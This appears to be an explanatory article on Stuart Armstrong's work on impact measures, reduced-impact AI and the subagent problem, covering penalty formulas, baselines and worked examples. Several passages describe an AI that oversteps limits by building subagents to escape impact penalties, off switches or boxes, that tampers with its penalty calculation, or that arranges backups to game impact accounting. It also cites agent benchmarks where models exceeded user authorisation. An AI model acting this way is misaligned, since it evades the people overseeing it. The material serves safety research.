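# Stuart Armstrong on subagents and impact measures: limiting the side effects of AI agents

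## Side effects and the idea of penalising them

An impact measure is a number for how much an AI agent has changed the world. Designers subtract it, with some weight, from the reward the agent earns for its task, so that the agent does the job with as little disturbance as possible. Most work on the idea concerns reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In a 2020 blog post, *Appendix*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that an agent can often build a second agent, called a subagent, without triggering the penalty, and that the subagent can then become very powerful and reshape the world without triggering it either.

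### The vase and the list

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Its designers reward it only for moving the box. Walking through the vase is quicker than walking round it and doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. The broken vase is a side effect, a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not require and its designers did not want.

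The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a list of penalties would have to cover every such disruption in every room where the robot might work. An agent that maximises its reward will sacrifice any amount of something missing from the list for a tiny gain on the task, which is why Amodei and colleagues describe a reward for one aspect of a large environment as implicit indifference to all the others. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the difficulty by dividing the reward into two parts. The first covers the task, and designers can foresee what matters there fairly easily because they built the agent for it. The second has to cover how the agent should treat everything else, including all that should stay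 as it is.

One proposal is therefore to penalise change in general. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning, so one penalty might serve many tasks. Random changes are also more likely to hurt than to help, since people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people may agree more readily on whether a change is big than on whether it is good. For example, two enemies can dispute the merits of an invasion but agree that it is a large event. However, a general penalty also falls on welcome changes. Lindner and colleagues point out that an impact penalty would discourage a factory's control system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

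Tests of today's language-model agents also find these unwanted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven models 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and checked whether the user had authorised each change they made. An agent oversteps, for example, if it cancels one meeting as asked and then cancels the whole series. The models overstepped in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal, where an ordinary success score would miss the problem. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. On unambiguous tasks, the models overstepped in 4.1% of successful runs. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports one more serious case, in which GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine, a computer that exists as software on a cloud service, and could not undo the deletion.

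Lindner and colleagues confine the term "side effect" to effects that would remain even if the agent had found the best possible way of earning its reward. The broken vase fits this definition, because the robot is already good at its job and more skill would not prevent the damage. The failures above may not fit it, since an agent that deletes a machine by mistake may simply be bad at its job, and better training might fix that.

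### States, policies and values

Much of the literature uses gridworlds, boards of squares on which a simulated robot moves one square per turn. A simple example is a corridor running from west to east, with a button at its eastern end and a robot three squares west of the button.

A state is a complete description of the board at one moment, for example that the robot is three squares from the button and nobody has pressed the button yet. An action is something the robot can do on its turn, such as step east. Doing nothing is also an action, called the no-op and written ∅. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "step east until you stand on the button". A reward function assigns the robot a number each turn, called the reward. In the corridor, the reward might be 1 the first time the robot stands on the button and 0 at all other times.

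The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward k turns away is multiplied by γ to the power k. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it is one turn away and 0.81 if it is two turns away.

The optimal value V of a state is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from that state if it acts as well as possible. When the robot is three squares away, it needs three turns, so V = 0.9³ = 0.729. The action value Q of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes that action first and acts as well as possible afterwards. V is always the largest of the state's Q values. A step east is the best first move, so it has Q = V = 0.729. The no-op wastes a turn and has Q = 0.9⁴ = 0.656. A step west wastes two turns, one to go and one to come back, and has Q = 0.9⁵ = 0.590.

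Under these definitions, a state can have a value for a reward function even if the robot isn't pursuing that reward. If a second button lay two squares to the robot's west, the state would have a value of 0.81 for a reward function that rewards pressing it, even if the robot never went there. These values describe what the robot could do, and several later penalties use them to measure its power.

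### Reward minus penalty

With an impact penalty in place, the agent maximises

R0 − ωD

where R0 is the primary reward, the one for the task, D is the impact penalty, and ω is a positive weight that the designers choose. Other papers write the weight as β, λ or μ. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why they prefer a penalty to a ban. A rule that forbids all irreversible change would stop a kitchen robot from ever making an omelette, however much its owner wanted one, because an omelette needs broken eggs. Under a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the vase.

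D combines two choices, which designers can make separately. One is the baseline, the state with which the penalty compares the actual state of the world. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but Amodei and colleagues saw that an agent with this baseline would resist every change, including natural processes and the actions of other people. They suggested comparing the actual world with the one in which the agent had stayed passive, so that the penalty covers only changes the agent caused. Passivity is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly goes passive while carrying a heavy box may drop it, and a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Researchers have since tried several baselines built on inaction. In all of them, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, the baseline is a reference point for measuring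 change, not a standard for how well the agent performs.

The other choice is how to measure distance from the baseline. The result depends heavily on how the designers describe a state. For example, they could describe a spinning fan as a constant part of the room or as something that changes all the time. Measuring only the size of a change can also mislead. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The system would favour whichever reaction yields the least waste for the most product, even if that waste is toxic and the heavier waste from another reaction is harmless oxygen. Naiff and Goel take from Armstrong a more extreme case, in which an AI's actions tip the Earth slightly off balance and shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, the death of all humans would be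 trivial in comparison. A usable measure therefore has to reflect what people care about, which removes some of the simplicity that made a general penalty attractive.

Naiff and Goel add that the agent needs a model of the world. It has to predict both what its action will lead to and what would have happened otherwise, and the penalty is only as good as those predictions.

### Choosing the weight

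Suppose the robot with the box can choose between two plans. The direct plan goes through the vase, with a reward of 10 and a penalty D of 5. The detour goes round the vase and takes longer, with a reward of 8 and a penalty of 0. Doing nothing scores 0, the direct plan scores 10 − 5ω and the detour scores 8, so the detour scores highest when ω exceeds 0.4.

| Weight ω | Direct plan | Detour | Nothing | Choice if the detour is open | Choice if the detour is blocked |
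|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 8 | 0 | Direct plan | Direct plan |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 0 | Detour | Direct plan |
| 3 | −5 | 8 | 0 | Detour | Nothing |

At ω = 0.2 the penalty does not protect the vase, because the robot gains two points by going straight and loses only one for breaking it. A high weight does no harm as long as a penalty-free route exists, but if something blocks the detour, the robot stops working once ω exceeds 2. Between 0.4 and 2, it goes round the vase if it can and otherwise breaks it. Whether that is right depends on how much the owner wants the box moved, which the formula cannot determine. Someone therefore has to choose the weight, which sets how much the task counts relative to effects on the rest of the world.

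The weight ω can also be read as a budget for impact. Capping D at 4 would exclude the direct plan and allow the detour. Any ω above 0.4 has the same effect when both routes are open. Lindner and colleagues describe this equivalence in terms of optimisation, where the right weight gives the same solution as a limit on impact.

Designers might start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does its job. Naiff and Goel call this safe in principle, provided the agent goes from useless to harmful gradually, with a useful range of weights in between. Lindner and colleagues warn that the tuning may skip that range. Suppose the measure in the example is cruder and also counts muddy footprints on the carpet, which gives the detour a penalty of 3.8. The robot now takes the detour only if ω is between about 1.67 and 2.11. A designer who starts at 10 and keeps halving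 the weight sees the robot idle at 10, 5 and 2.5. At 1.25, the direct plan scores 3.75 and the detour 3.25, so the robot breaks the vase. With a real system, the designer may not notice the damage, since some of it may appear only much later.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found the trade-off in language-model agents that could grant one team favours at the expense of another, absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the risky cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the teams that had asked succeeded less often by the same margin. A recent proposal in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This helps with the size of ω, but if D is zero for a harmful action, the penalty is zero at any weight,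 and a subagent exploits this weakness.

### What "subagent" means

Armstrong uses "subagent" to mean a separate agent that the main agent builds or programs, and whose actions do not count as the main agent's own. In his examples, a robot builds a second robot from nearby parts.

Some writers also use "subagent" for the parts of a single mind, such as the mental modules and decision processes that make up a person. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses the name "subsystem alignment" for a related worry, that an agent's parts may work against each other. Armstrong's subagent is separate from the agent that made it, and the two can cooperate perfectly.

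Programmers also use "subagent" for a helper process in AI coding tools. In an example from Simon Willison's weblog, a coding agent starts an "Explore" subagent, pauses while the helper searches a website's code, and then receives a summary that it needs for its edits. Willison also describes specialists that review code, run tests or look for bugs. Such a helper normally reports back to its parent, whereas Armstrong's subagent acts on the world by itself and may never report to anyone. The two senses could still overlap. If a designer penalised only the edits that the parent made directly, a helper with permission to change files would fit Armstrong's definition.

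No sharp test separates subagents from everything else an agent might set in motion. In a 2015 post, *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong asked whether subagents include corporations, employees, or ideas that spread through a population and make people act on them. The best definition he could find was a reactive intelligence with the ability to plan, but he saw that an AI could program its subagent not to behave "reactively" in whatever way the definition specified. Without a reliable definition, designers cannot simply forbid subagents. Armstrong hoped at the time that limiting the agent's total influence would work instead, because the limit would also cover influence through a subagent.

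## Armstrong's reduced-impact proposals, 2012–2017

The hope that limiting an AI's influence would also contain its subagents rested on work Armstrong began in 2012. His blog post that year, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, observed that when a superintelligent AI pursues a goal without restraint, that goal is the most important fact about the future. If the AI is about to turn the planet into paperclips, it hardly matters who wins the next US election. Conversely, if an AI has little impact, knowing its goal is little help in predicting the future, and the world with the AI looks much like the world without it. Armstrong wanted to measure the difference between those two worlds and penalize the AI for it, so that even a badly designed AI would leave people time to correct their mistakes.

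### The master and the disciple

This comparison needs a precise meaning for "the world without the AI". Armstrong imagined a "master" AI whose only action is to write the source code of a "disciple" AI. The code travels along a wire, where a random event X either lets it through (X = 1) or erases it (X = 0), in which case there is no disciple. The designers want to use the disciple, so they make X = 1 very likely, but X = 0 has to remain possible so that the master can estimate what the world would be like in that case.

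In Armstrong's example, the master earns a reward for each paperclip the disciple makes, up to a thousand. If the reward were unlimited, enough paperclips would outweigh any penalty. With the cap, making a thousand paperclips in an ordinary factory already earns almost the full reward.

The disciple resembles a subagent, since another agent builds it and it then acts on its own. But the penalty compares whole worlds, so it covers everything the disciple does and the effects of any machine the disciple builds.

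The obvious penalty calculates how likely each possible world is if X = 1 and if X = 0, then adds up the differences. This fails because the disciple is part of the world. A world with a working disciple has a probability near 0 if X = 0, and a world without one has a probability near 0 if X = 1. No world is likely in both cases, so the differences add up to about 2, the largest possible total, whether the disciple makes one paperclip or conquers the Earth.

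Armstrong's solution was coarse graining, which groups similar worlds and compares the groups' probabilities. Two worlds belong to the same group if they match on a long list of measurements, such as each country's GDP, the sewage each city pumps, the price of circus tickets and the pesticide strawberry growers use. The disciple's existence is not on the list, so a world with a quiet disciple can fall into the same group as a world without one. Armstrong called this method "twenty (million) questions".

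### Twenty billion questions

The fullest version of the proposal is *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), which Armstrong wrote with Benjamin Levinstein, a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They dropped the master and let X stand for the AI being on and ¬X ("not X") for the AI staying off. The signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Their baseline is therefore the world in which the signal was blocked and the AI never came on. This is an early form of what later papers call the initial inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.

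They kept the general form R0 − ωD, with a cap on R0, and raised the number of questions from twenty million to twenty billion. The penalty is

D = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

where w is a possible world and V_w is the list of values that all the variables take in it. P(V_w | X) is the probability of exactly that list if the AI is on, and P(V_w | ¬X) is its probability if the AI is off. D is the largest gap between the two for any list. Suppose there are only two variables, air pressure in Dhaka (normal or odd) and the Shanghai stock exchange (up or down), which gives four possible lists.

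| Dhaka, Shanghai | AI off | AI on, makes paperclips | AI on, takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, up | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Normal, down | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Odd, up | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Odd, down | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Penalty D | – | 0.01 | 0.43 |

In practice, the variables would number in the billions and be as varied as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of variables, so even 300 two-valued variables give 2³⁰⁰ groups, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An AI looking for a loophole would have to satisfy every constraint at once, which should become harder with each new variable.

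The variables don't need exact definitions. For example, designers could define the Shanghai closing prices as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but its state would still sort worlds into groups. Most other proposals for safe AI goals require someone to define terms such as "harm" correctly. Here the designers only need to leave out variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. The whole county's electricity use is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

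Taken literally, though, the maximum D can be tiny even after a takeover that shifts the world from one vast set of groups to another. With so many groups, each may have a tiny probability whether the AI is on or off, and the gap between two probabilities cannot exceed the larger one. A larger ω could compensate, but the designers would have to know how thinly the probabilities are spread across the groups. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum but do not work one out.

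They also concede that an AI in full control of the world could set every variable to any value. The penalty therefore has to deter the AI before it gains that control. Armstrong suggested basing the penalty on the largest gap at any moment, so that an AI couldn't seize power and then cancel the penalty by restoring everything. In 2020 he proved that the "twenty billion questions" measure, with one choice of baseline, still works when the agent builds a subagent.

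### Chaos and the butterfly effect

Every action has some effect on everything that happens later, because small disturbances grow in chaotic systems such as the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently and changes the result. They think this should not count as high impact, since many other small things could have swung the same election.

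Their penalty handles the case by relying on what the AI can't predict. The AI estimates how likely each outcome is if it is on and how likely it is if it is off, then subtracts. If it can't tell which way breakfast will shift the vote, the two estimates are the same and the difference is zero. In the 2012 post, Armstrong warned against estimating the difference directly, because an AI might know that its existence will move a hurricane somewhere without knowing where, and it would then expect a large difference from any action.

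Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected in the comments on that post. He expected such an AI to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. He thought a huge penalty on changes to the world would obviously lead to an AI that exerts enormous power.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the cap on the reward prevents this. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1. A penalty that reliably exceeds 1 for massive nanotechnology would therefore rule it out. Christiano added that truly chaotic effects do not change the AI's estimates. Someone's sneeze may be one of a million causes of a hurricane, but if the other causes are uncertain, knowing about the sneeze does not change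 the probability of the hurricane.

The reply assumes that the AI can always avoid a large impact by doing nothing, and another commenter described a case in which it can't. Researchers ask an AI whether a computer program ever stops. The AI works out that the answer will complete a proof, that the proof will lead to a new source of energy, and that staying silent would reveal how important the answer is. Every option has a large impact that the AI can foresee, so it has a reason to interfere with what happens next. Armstrong and Levinstein later proposed a partial remedy, a sealed box that hides whether the AI is on. The AI's existence would then have no visible effects, and only its decisions would count.

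Armstrong answered that an AI able to foresee a large gap would output nothing, which is safe but useless. To avoid this, he wanted variables that nobody can predict after a small disturbance but that shift predictably after a large one, and he admitted that this was a lot to ask. The exchange left him with a plausible defence against unforeseeable butterfly effects, but useful work usually has foreseeable effects.

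### Other definitions of low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein also tried to do without a list of variables. One alternative measures how important it is to know whether the AI is on. It takes a large set of possible goals and a large set of facts about the world, and sets

D = max over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

where u′ is one of the goals, S is some selection of the facts and E is the expected value. If the AI has little impact, then learning that it is on should barely change how well any of these goals will turn out. Ideally the set would include everything humans might care about, and they suggest that an AI could help to choose it. This definition is an ancestor of later penalties that also use many goals at once.

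A related idea in the 2012 post is to penalise an AI for reversing the relative importance of facts. In an ordinary year, the name of the next US president is more important than the fact that some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If an AI is about to take over, the order reverses. An AI under this penalty could conquer the world only by using facts that were going to matter anyway.

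Another definition treats low impact as undetectability. If someone lived in London in the 19th century and no trace of them remains, they probably had little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein consider whether an ideal reasoner could tell that the AI had been on from all the events at some later time, perhaps after fifty years. Since a perfect reasoner with all the evidence might always be able to tell, they instead ask what fraction of the evidence it would need before the odds reached ten to one. Their formula sets the penalty equal to this fraction, which must be the wrong way round, because the reasoner would need a larger fraction to detect an AI that leaves few traces. The penalty should therefore fall as the fraction rises.

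Finally, they consider comparing only the shapes of the two probability distributions. An unconstrained AI would steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes, while the range would be wide without it. The usual measure of the distance between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite here because X is certain in one case and impossible in the other. Other measures stay finite, but an AI might produce a distribution with the right shape in a world it had completely reorganised. Of these definitions, only twenty billion questions comes with much detail about what a designer would measure.

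### Getting useful work from a low-impact AI

Lowering the weight ω until the AI does something useful risks skipping the safe range, as described earlier. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that a safe range always exists. News that an AI had done anything might spread and influence AI research, economic policy and even philosophy. If the AI can foresee this, it must either do nothing or accept a large impact.

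Armstrong and Levinstein's alternative is to exempt the effects people want. Suppose the AI sends a message O, and a second device sends a random message if the AI is off, so that O is possible in both cases. The designers then compare P(V_w | X, O) with P(V_w | ¬X, O). Both worlds contain the same message, so its consequences cancel out and only the AI's other effects count. The message can still be dangerous, and Armstrong and Levinstein call this an unsafe output channel. The method blocks every other route, so people know that any danger comes from the message.

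They can narrow the exemption further by exempting a result instead of a message. For example, an AI might recommend one stock out of a thousand. If the AI is off, a device picks one at random. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce a success. Without the AI, the probability of that is 1 in 1,000. If the AI gives good advice, the resulting world is much like one in which the device happened to pick the best stock, so the penalty is small even though the AI has made success far more likely. However, the announcement must not become the AI's goal, because the AI could arrange a false one.

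### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong also wanted a large effect without any exemption. In a 2013 post, *Reduced impact AI*, he imagined a comet heading for Earth and a giant laser on the Moon that could vaporise it. In *High impact from low impact*, posted in April 2015, he used an asteroid instead and divided the task of aiming the laser between two AIs. The paper with Levinstein calls them Alice and Bob.

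Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. Alice's reward and penalty depend only on worlds where Bob is off. Nobody supplies the right y-coordinate in those worlds, so the laser misses and the asteroid hits the Earth whatever Alice does. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore changes almost nothing, and Alice earns its reward with almost no penalty. The same holds for Bob, whose reward and penalty depend only on worlds where Alice is off. In reality both are on, so the laser has both coordinates and destroys the asteroid. If Alice tried to escape and take over, this would also change the worlds where Bob is off, so the penalty would still apply.

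The design doesn't rely on deceiving Alice, which answers one reader's objection that Alice would surely guess the trick. Alice can be almost certain that Bob is on, but worlds with Bob in them have no weight in its score. The scheme breaks down, however, if the AIs are robots that can move around and meet. Each would then have to act as if the other were off while watching it work, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

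One commenter raised a more damaging objection, that Alice might start a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware and sell only to people who would not withdraw their money before the asteroid struck. Alice counts only worlds where the asteroid soon wipes out the consequences, but in the real world it never arrives, so the penalty misses any plan whose effects the asteroid would have cut short. Vanessa Kosoy, also an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in a comment on Armstrong's announcement, *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe AI that only solves mathematical problems could find the coordinates. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, a "correct" coordinate might exploit some way of influencing the world that nobody intended.

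Armstrong himself found a flaw that involves a subagent. Alice could build a robot that outputs the right x-coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Bob is almost certainly on, but Alice's penalty ignores every world in which that is true, so the robot could start a war without affecting the score.

Armstrong noted this danger briefly in the April post and later looked for a fix. Alice can't predict every situation the robot will meet, so a robot that is harmless whenever Bob is off is probably harmless in general, as long as its behaviour doesn't depend on Bob. Armstrong proposed a test for this dependence. Alice would lose reward if a hypothetical superintelligence could work out from Alice's output that it mattered whether Bob was on or off. He regarded the idea as promising but unfinished.

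The paper describes the same difficulty in terms of concepts. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that an AI could learn a general concept of low impact from the worlds in which the other AI is off, and write it into a subagent that would then act in the real world. But "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also fits everything the AI has learned. People can see that this concept is artificial, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem with "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. All the evidence gathered before that date fits "grue" as well as "green".

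### Problems the paper leaves open

Armstrong and Levinstein end with several difficulties for their approach. The AI might find a loophole that people missed. It also calculates the penalty with its own system for estimating probabilities, which it might alter. For example, if the penalty is in effect defined as "whatever that box over there outputs", the AI can tamper with the box. They mention the argument that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment in its future versions, but do not find it fully reassuring.

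Many low-impact AIs could also have a large impact together. Designers could make each AI indifferent to the others, but Armstrong and Levinstein call this a patch and would prefer a proof that no further problems exist. They point out that repeated patching stops when people run out of objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

### Why subagents are hard to forbid

The subagent in the asteroid example exploits one particular assumption, but in September 2015, in *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong argued that the problem is general. Engineers can easily install an off switch, and they can motivate an AI to let people press it. But if the AI has already built subagents to carry on its task, pressing the switch achieves little. Even an AI that wants to shut itself down has no reason to shut down its subagents too.

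Other restrictions fail in the same way, because a subagent with the same goal and fewer restrictions is nearly always useful to an AI, whatever the AI's goal. An AI with limited computing time can use it to build a subagent without the limit. An AI confined to a box can stay there and arrange for a copy of itself to run outside. An AI designed to settle for a good enough result can get one by building a subagent that maximises.

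Forbidding subagents would require defining them. Armstrong's hard cases included corporations, employees, a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate, and a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be a work of art or a slow computer. In March 2015, in *Detecting agents and subagents*, he had already tried a definition based on importance, meaning how valuable a piece of information about the world at one moment would be for predicting the future. If a superintelligent AI has just started, the most important piece of information is the AI. If importance suddenly drops in one place and rises in another, the AI may have built a subagent. One reader replied that this really defined powerful things, and by September Armstrong agreed that the method detects influential decisions, of which building a subagent is only one.

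In a January 2016 follow-up, *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong explained that an approximate definition of a subagent isn't enough, because the AI would have an incentive to build a subagent that the definition missed. Suppose designers try to rule out subagents by requiring that the AI's influence end if the AI stops. The AI could meet this requirement by building powerful subagents that carefully undo their work if anyone destroys the AI. These subagents would be just as powerful while the AI kept running.

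In the same post, Armstrong tests whether information processing could identify a subagent. An AI wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the rest. Someone will announce the right door, but only after the AI has gone to sleep. A robot that picks a door at random has a 1% chance of finding the paperclip, while one that listens to the announcement is certain to find it. The difference measures how much the robot decides for itself. But a guard at the doors complicates the measure, because a robot with a large enough bomb can remove the guard without thinking, while an unarmed robot would have to negotiate. He expected this approach to fail too without a further idea.

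The remaining option was to allow subagents but limit their influence with a reduced-impact penalty. Armstrong thought the undetectability version was the most promising, because an AI that had to erase all traces of itself would also have to erase its subagents. But he warned that if the definition of influence had a loophole, the subagents would still exist and could exploit it.

Yudkowsky described such a loophole in his 2016 article *Low impact*, crediting Armstrong with the underlying problem. Suppose two AIs have the same task and each would take over if the other did nothing. Each assigns itself almost no impact because its own inaction would change almost nothing, however much the two do together. A single AI could create this situation by building a backup agent during one task. The backup adds nothing to the impact of that task if the two agents together take the same steps the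 AI would have taken alone. On the next task, each agent then counts its own impact as almost zero. Designers could count the backup's effects on later tasks as part of the AI's impact, but this would give the AI a reason to prepare the world in advance, for example by taking control of the weather now so that its later actions disturb it less.

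## Penalties on what an agent can reach or achieve, 2018–2020

Twenty billion questions measures the state of the world, so someone has to choose which variables to measure. From 2018, researchers tried measuring the agent's options instead, meaning what it could still do after an action, whether or not it ever would. A robot that breaks a vase can never again reach a state in which that vase is intact, but one that moves a chair can move it back. Counting lost options therefore separates the two cases without anyone having to list vases as valuable. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both work this way, and Armstrong later used his subagent argument against both.

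### Relative reachability

The reachability of a state y from a state x is a number between 0 and 1. If the agent needs N steps to get from x to y by the fastest route, reach(x, y) = γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If the outcomes of actions are partly random, reachability is the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy. With γ = 1, reachability depends only on whether the agent can get to y, not on how long it takes.

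The simplest penalty built on this idea is 1 − reach(s, s′), where s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline. It measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. However, any irreversible change makes the baseline unreachable and raises the penalty to its maximum of 1, so a robot that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues solved this by considering every state, and not only the baseline. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability:

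D = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. The maximum with 0 means that losses count and gains do not.

They illustrate the formula with two vases, A and B, which the robot can break but not repair. This gives four possible states. Suppose both vases are intact in the baseline state, the robot breaks vase A, and γ = 0.9.

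| State x | Reachability from the baseline | Reachability after breaking A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only A broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B broken | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The losses add up to 1.9, so D = 1.9/4 = 0.475. If the robot then breaks vase B as well, it can reach only the state with both vases broken. Measured against the same baseline, the losses are 1, 0.9 and 0.9, and D rises to 0.7. The simple penalty would be 1 in both cases.

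The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sample of representative states instead. The formula also gives every state the same weight, although people care far more about some than others. The researchers propose that an agent could learn suitable weights from human feedback.

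### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) considers which goals an agent can achieve rather than which states it can reach. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume that designers will get the reward function wrong and correct it later. A correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed the equipment it needs to pursue the corrected reward. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct reward, even though nobody knows yet what that is.

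Their solution is to preserve the agent's ability to pursue many other rewards. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and a broken machine makes it harder to produce every kind of widget it could have made. An action that barely affects the agent's ability to achieve a varied set of goals probably barely affects its ability to achieve the correct one.

The designers supply a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, which the agent is not asked to pursue. For each one, the agent estimates the attainable utility, the expected reward it could get if it pursued that reward as well as possible. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

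Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is the action value for the auxiliary reward Rᵢ. Each term compares taking the action with doing nothing for one turn, on the assumption that the agent would pursue Rᵢ from then on. The agent then maximises

R0(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where λ is the weight, written ω elsewhere, and Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by it prevents the penalty from growing merely because the auxiliary rewards are large numbers.

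For the robot with two vases, suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, each of which gives 1 for every turn that begins with a certain condition satisfied. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every turn from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Auxiliary reward pays while | Q of breaking A | Q of doing nothing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is intact | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| A is broken | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| B is intact | 10 | 10 | 0 |

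If the robot breaks vase A, it collects the first reward this turn and never again. Breaking the vase now instead of next turn also lets it start collecting the second reward one turn earlier. The penalty is 9 + 0.9 + 0 = 9.9 and the scale is 10 + 8.1 + 10 = 28.1, so D is about 0.35. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the robot's reward falls by about 0.24. It would still break the vase if doing so added more than that to its reward.

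The second row shows how AUP differs from relative reachability, which ignores gains. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because an agent that has been switched off can't collect any reward, so disabling its off switch increases its attainable utility for almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would miss this. The same reasoning applies to other ways of gaining power, though Turner (2022) says that *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the work, offers no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can hold an agent back from making desirable changes.

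They also show that AUP becomes relative reachability if each state has its own auxiliary reward, which is 1 when the agent first reaches that state, and the penalty counts only losses.

The auxiliary rewards do not need to represent what people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and some later versions of AUP use only the agent's own reward. A more recent variant, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions.

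### What counts as doing nothing

Both measures need a baseline. The simplest, the starting-state baseline, gives an agent a reason to resist even changes it did not cause, a behaviour called interference. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this in a small sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The robot has to reach a goal square elsewhere in the room. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the robot can no longer reach any state in which the dish exists. This is a loss compared with the starting state, so the robot has an incentive to take the dish off the belt.

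The initial inaction baseline, which Armstrong and Levinstein used in an early form, removes this incentive, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the robot had never acted. But it fails in a different case. Suppose a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so once the robot has rescued it, the robot is penalized on every turn that the vase stays intact. If the penalty is 1 per turn and fifteen turns are left, keeping the vase safe adds 15 to the total penalty. The robot has already collected its reward, so it does better by putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing the good effect of a task to lower the penalty is called offsetting.

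The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last step only. The agent incurs a penalty once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The AUP formula above uses this baseline because it compares each action with ∅ from the current state.

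Looking only one step back misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the moving belt, the vase is still intact immediately afterwards, just as it would be if the robot had done nothing. A few turns later it falls off and breaks. By then, one turn of inaction would not prevent the break, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and the robot is never penalized for it.

### Inaction rollouts

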